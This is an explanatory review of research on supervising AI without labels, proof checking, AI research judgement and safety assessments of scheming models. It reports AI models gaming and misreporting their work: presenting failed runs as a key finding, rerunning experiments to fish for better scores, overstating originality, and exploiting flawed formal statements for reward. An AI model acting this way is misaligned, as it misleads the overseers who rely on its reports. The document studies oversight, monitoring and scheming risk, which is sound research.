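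**Questions with no answer.** The last dataset mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and be confident only about the math. The researchers measured this by

relative confidence = ½ Var(math scores) / Var(all scores)

where the two kinds of question count equally in the total. If both kinds have the same average score, but the math scores have a variance of 1 and the political scores 0.04, relative confidence is 0.5/0.52, or 96%. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50%.

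Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. Contrast-consistent search partly learned to separate math from politics. Bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, so it would have presented a consistent political bias to users as fact.

Canavan and colleagues conclude that no method worked reliably on any of the three challenges, although ensembles and combined methods sometimes helped. The study did not cover weak-to-strong training or methods that fine-tune the whole model, and larger models that can reason before answering might do better. Mixing school math with political opinions is also artificial. The researchers made the tests easier by using correct answers to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true" and which layer of the network to examine. A developer without correct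 answers would have to make those choices some other way.

### Testing where no labels exist

All the scores in these studies come from comparing a model's answers with correct labels. Developers who have such labels can train on them directly, so they need elicitation only for tasks where they have no labels and cannot compute the score. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using an elicitation method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method didn't work, no one would know until serious harm occurred.

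Missing labels also make it harder to develop a good method. Researchers used correct answers to decide when to stop training, to pick the layer for a probe, and to guide nine agents through 800 hours of experiments. Consistency checks can replace some of these uses, but a set of answers, like a set of forecasts, can be consistent and still wrong. In 2023, Burns and colleagues listed estimating a model's errors without labels as an open problem.

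Forecasts partly solve this problem because a supervisor can score them later. A company could also choose a few large programs at random and pay a team to examine each for months. These checks would test a method on questions the supervisor could not answer during training. They would not help with tampering that the team misses even after months of examination, as in the vault example.

### How far success on simulated gaps carries over

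Optimists can reply that engineers must often rely on tests that only resemble real use. If a method closes the gap between weak and strong models across many tasks and model sizes, that is some evidence that it will close the gap between people and a more capable AI. Burns and colleagues were encouraged by how widespread the effect was.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the simulated gaps were chosen. Researchers can only use gaps where somebody knows the answers, so the simulated gaps are not random draws from the same population as the real gap. If they were independent random draws, a developer whose method succeeded on all 22 could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 13% of that population. But the method will be used on cases chosen because they are unlike those in the test, as in a search for new alloys.

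Burns and colleagues identify two ways in which their simulation may be too easy. A strong model has had little practice at imitating a small model's mistakes, but it has read a great deal of human writing and may be very good at imitating human mistakes. The strong model may also have seen the answers to many test questions, or to similar ones, in its training text, which would not contain knowledge that no person has. They tested the second concern with an image model that had never seen category labels during its original training, and it still clearly outperformed the weaker model that supervised it.

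A task that models can do better than people is a better test of the first concern. In a 2025 study, Wen and colleagues used the task of identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man, with the bloggers' own profiles providing the correct answers. People were right about 60% of the time. The unsupervised method was right 80% of the time, as was a model trained on correct labels. A human simulator would have scored about 60%, so the method recovered something that people did not know. This is probably the optimists' best result, but it comes from a single task with five human annotators, and an author's gender is a familiar fact that leaves traces in ordinary writing.

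Results across simulated gaps are also too inconsistent to support the optimists' reply. Recovery was high on language tasks and low on predicting people's preferences. As the strong model got larger, recovery rose on language tasks but fell on chess, so the trend does not show what would happen with a much larger gap. The method that worked on small models gave no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, and changing the kind of data lowered scores in the 2026 stress tests. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that these methods tend to work when the intended concept stands out clearly in the model. That is useful for deciding which methods to develop, but a developer without labels cannot reliably confirm that the truth is what stands out.

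*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes including the quality of supervision in the training data. The model learns how judgments change with the quality of the evaluator, and at deployment the developer asks it for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. The bail studies extrapolate in a similar way from real judges to a supremely lenient one. A developer could test part of the idea by withholding the best evaluators' labels and checking whether the model predicts them from the others. The developer would still have no labels for the step from the best real evaluator to an ideal one.

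## Mathematical proofs and research judgement

A supervisor who doesn't know the answer to a question may still be able to recognize a correct answer. In mathematics, a computer can do this by checking every step of a proof. By late 2026, AI models had used such checks to settle famous open problems, but models of the same generation were much worse at judging which research was worth doing.

### How a proof checker works

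Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a mathematician first defines an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. The mathematician then writes the two numbers as 2k and 2m and their sum as 2(k + m), which fits the definition. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a proof, whatever its length, only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results.

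The kernel checks a proof unlike any written before as reliably as it checks a familiar one. The search for proofs therefore avoids a problem in the search for new proteins and alloys, where a larger search finds more designs that the model overrates. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's attempts at a proof is correct. A thousand attempts then have a 63% chance of including a correct proof, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance, and the kernel will identify any correct proof among them. If human reviewers checked the attempts instead and wrongly accepted 1% of the bad ones, they would accept about ten wrong proofs for every correct one.

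A reliable check can also supply the reward in training. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program checks each one, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score above the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the question because every attempt equals the average.

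On many math questions, the grading program only compares the model's final answer with a stored one. Experts have to write the stored answers, and the comparison can go wrong. When an answer is missing, some of the methods that Yang and colleagues implement substitute the answer most of the model's attempts agree on. This rewards consistency and can reinforce a shared mistake. A proof checker needs only the statement to be proved, not a stored answer, so a model can train on statements that nobody has proved yet.

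### Two results from late 2026

The logic problem 3-SAT is to decide whether any assignment of values to n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Checking one assignment takes a single pass through the list, but there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, or more than 10³⁰ for 100 variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with n.

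OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 and supplied a proof in Lean. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres. These match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

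Both were open-ended design problems, since the models had to produce an algorithm or a shape that was not in any existing record. They are strong evidence that AI can solve such problems when attempts can be checked easily and reliably. But the model must also be able to produce a correct attempt at least occasionally. For instance, the question of whether P equals NP is still open because no one has found a correct proof either way.

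### What the checker leaves open

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement is the one people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone writes this in Lean but forgets to exclude zero, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will correctly accept a disproof of the flawed statement. The opposite mistake is to include an assumption that can never hold, which makes the statement true whatever it concludes. For example, any claim about all even primes greater than 2 is true because there are none.

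Training rewards a model as much for exploiting such slips as for finding real proofs. People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof. For the Poincaré result, they need to confirm that the Lean definitions of "sphere" and "smooth" are the standard ones.

The checker also cannot show whether a theorem matters, since it accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts one that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The refutation is important because many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support, but the Lean proof does not show this.

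### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks from "fuzzy" ones, using terms from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about an output.

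Much of research consists of fuzzy tasks, such as choosing a problem or deciding what a result implies. Fuzzy tasks are not always hard to supervise. People can't define exactly what makes an image a picture of a bus, but they recognize buses reliably, so their labels are good. Supervision is difficult when human judgment is systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, for example, most physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it.

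### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several proposals for each research question. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with the researchers in the other pair, so the higher figure was not simply the result of partners persuading each other. They then kept only the 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these comparisons 77% of the time.

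The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Even this may be partly luck, because a model that guessed would score at least 60% about one time in 26, and the best of 20 guessing models would more likely than not reach that score. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November and found two newer models near chance and one below it. A score slightly below 50% could also be luck, but the newer models' greater general ability did not help much.

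Fable 5 did better on 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions, scoring 69%. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it and too little to whether the research would be worthwhile.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas of AI produced in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals only slightly worse in presentation but much worse in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. The paper concludes that these ideas were weak rather than overlooked. However, the experts were predicting success, and they might have underrated unfamiliar ideas that would have worked.

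Researchers can avoid relying on experts' opinions by using a measurable proxy. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations, and the models did badly. *TastyBench* suggests that this proxy may be flawed. A paper may gather citations quickly because it is useful, or because its topic is fashionable.

### Measured results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores models by the results of experiments. It has eight AI research tasks, each with a numerical score, on topics such as choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model decides which experiments to run and how to interpret them, while a fixed coding agent carries them out. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

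Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best attempt on each task served as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of computing time and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

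These tasks have a quick and reliable measure of progress, which real research often lacks. In altered versions of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with only four tasks, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. The models sensibly built their own tests, though an older model's tests often predicted the hidden score poorly.

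The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and found none with a structural component new to the literature. But they found none among the experts' submissions either, so the tasks may have left little room for invention.

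### Why the two tests disagree

The results of TASTE and TasteVal can both be right because the tests measure different abilities. In TasteVal, someone else has chosen the problem, and a poor experiment takes a few hours and provides information for the next one. In TASTE, the model has to choose between two proposals without seeing any results.

The tests also differ in what counts as a correct answer. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences, not how the research turned out. A model that disagrees with the experts may have poor judgment or may be right where they are wrong. Likewise, success on TasteVal does not show that a model can choose a good problem.

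Researchers could carry out both proposals in a random sample of the TASTE comparisons. That would show which methods worked, but people would still have to judge which findings mattered more for safety.

### Tests on complete projects

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard on any task in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a model meant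 to judge research.

In the October round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, an error that a program checking only the numbers would have missed.

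Epoch's results may make models look somewhat less useful than they are. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, only the tasks they fail will remain.

### Errors that reviewers miss

AI companies hope to use AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps establish whether the next is safe. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not "scheming", their term for pursuing a hidden goal.

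They argue that such an assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming. Nobody can safely deploy a powerful model to see whether it causes a disaster, so researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what these imply. If developers train agents on reviewers' approval, the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

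Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Human researchers also make systematic errors, and in most fields later work corrects them. Physicists, for example, gave up the aether after an 1887 experiment and Einstein's theory of 1905. In alignment, though, the first clear evidence that an assessment was too optimistic might be harm from a model already in use. This argument concerns future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch.

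### Ten studies that share an assumption

An overall assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten may be unreliable.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the error. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before any research. Each study gives a reassuring result 80% of the time for a safe model and 40% of the time for a scheming one. All the studies assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. There is a 20% chance that this assumption is false, in which case a scheming model gets a reassuring result as often as a safe one.

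Allowing for that possibility, a scheming model passes a single study with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. One reassuring study therefore multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.48/0.8, or 0.6. An assessor who treats the studies as independent will multiply by 0.6 for each one. But the assumption is either true for all of them or false for all of them, so after n reassuring studies the odds are really

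0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2

| Reassuring studies | Risk of scheming, if treated as independent | Correct risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 3 | 18% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 30 | less than 0.0001% | 17% |

After ten studies, the assessor underestimates the risk by a factor of almost 30, although each study reported its own uncertainty correctly. More studies of the same kind would make the assessor more confident without lowering the real risk. Testing the shared assumption would help much more. If researchers could reduce the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, the risk after ten reassuring studies would be about 2%.

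Human research has this problem too, since people in one field share methods and beliefs. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI agents, because copies of one model share their training and can produce far more papers than people can read closely. Readers can easily see that two papers use the same technique, but they may be unable to see a blind spot that both papers inherited from their authors' training data.

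### The case that judging is easier than producing

Jan Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people can supervise AI research because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. 3-SAT is a clear case, since checking a proposed solution is far quicker than finding one. Reviewing a paper also takes much less time than writing it, although reviewers often disagree. If evaluation is also easier in alignment research, people could use good ideas from AI agents that they would not have had themselves.

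Some alignment problems are also measurable, and AI agents may be able to do much of the work on those. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic's earlier experiment with automated researchers covered only weak-to-strong training.

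These results are good evidence that agents can improve performance on a safety measure that people have already defined. They don't show whether less deception on that measure means less deception in a larger model or in real use, which is the fuzzy part of the problem. Still, automating measurable work would be valuable. If it takes up 80% of researchers' time and agents take it over completely, the researchers can complete five times as many projects. They will also have five times as many fuzzy judgments to make, and they will miss more problems if they rush.

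In TASTE, researchers' first opinions of proposals agreed little more often than coin flips would have. This does not necessarily refute Leike's claim that judging work is easier than producing it, because judging a proposal requires predicting how the research will turn out, and finished work may be easier to judge. Agreement also improved with discussion and when confidence was taken into account. The harder objection to answer is that judging may still be too difficult to do reliably, even if it is easier than producing.

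How easy an answer is to check can also depend on what the answer is. If a 3-SAT problem has a solution, the solution itself is easily checked proof, but nobody knows a short way to prove in general that a problem has none. Safety claims are similar. One recorded example can show that a model sometimes deceives people, but a claim that it never will covers situations no one has tried. Leike's argument is therefore stronger for finding faults than for certifying that none remain.

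Replacing human reviewers with AI doesn't avoid the difficulty. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one automated paper reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". Bowkis and colleagues doubt that training on ever more verifiable tasks will improve judgment as well, as others hope. They argue that models write well, for example, because people can judge writing and have given good feedback on it, and that such feedback isn't available for tasks that people systematically misjudge.

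### Debate and decomposition

Task decomposition splits a hard question into parts that people can judge. This helps if the parts are easier than the whole, but the chance of at least one error grows with the number of parts. If a conclusion depends on 100 parts and a person has an independent 99% chance of judging each one correctly, the chance of judging them all correctly is about 37%.

Debate reduces how much a person has to check. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and the person judges which is right. Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten others, which each rest on ten more, making 1,000 basic steps. If one step is wrong, the attacker can point to the faulty claim at each level until the judge reaches that step. The judge then examines one basic step instead of 1,000. This works if the attacker can find the error and the judge can recognize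 it.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate is ready for safety assessments. Their criticism carries some weight because one of them, Geoffrey Irving, led the original 2018 proposal of debate. Some of the basic steps will be fuzzy, such as judging how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, and experts may disagree about them.

Debate also assumes that the parts combine by deduction, so that true steps guarantee a true conclusion. This fails in the example with ten studies, where each study is sound but combining them introduces the error. A good attacker could usefully point out the assumption the studies share. But the judge would then have to estimate how likely that assumption is to be false, and the answer depends almost entirely on that estimate.

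Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that preserve as much of its information as possible. People could check these more carefully and would have fewer connections to consider. Another model could score the new studies by using them to predict the original studies' conclusions. However, if the original studies share a false assumption, new studies that predict their conclusions perfectly will share it too.

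### Testing on finished research

Models could also be tested or trained on judgments whose results people already know, such as predictions of experimental outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. Prediction accuracy is a verifiable reward for one part of judgment, but it doesn't measure whether an experiment was worth running. A model can also learn to predict the results of a flawed honesty test without learning to recognize honesty.

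Another option, which Bowkis and colleagues recommend, is to use research that people completed after the model's training data ended. For example, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method, then compared the results with a published method that neither model had seen. They scored performance, so a model could have succeeded with an idea completely different from the published one.

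Sol's method achieved 15% of the published method's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none. Even Sol's gains seemed to come from copying older methods. Both models repeated nearly identical runs and reported the best scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Picking the best of ten identical runs raises the score by about 1.5 standard deviations on average without any improvement in the method. The write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully.

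This was only one published method, so the 15% is weak evidence about AI research in general. Such tests are also hard to keep fair. By the time Owen and Bye finished their report, newer models had probably seen the paper in training. Developers can't always tell what a model has seen. A commenter on the forum post *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noticed that the post listed a paper from December 2025 as memorized by a model released two months earlier.

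Even a fair test on finished research leaves out much of what makes judgment difficult. Journals mostly publish projects that succeeded, so the published record contains little about the ideas researchers rejected, some of which might have worked. The papers also have to be newer than the model, which limits the test to judgments whose results appeared within months and excludes questions like the existence of the aether, which took decades to settle.
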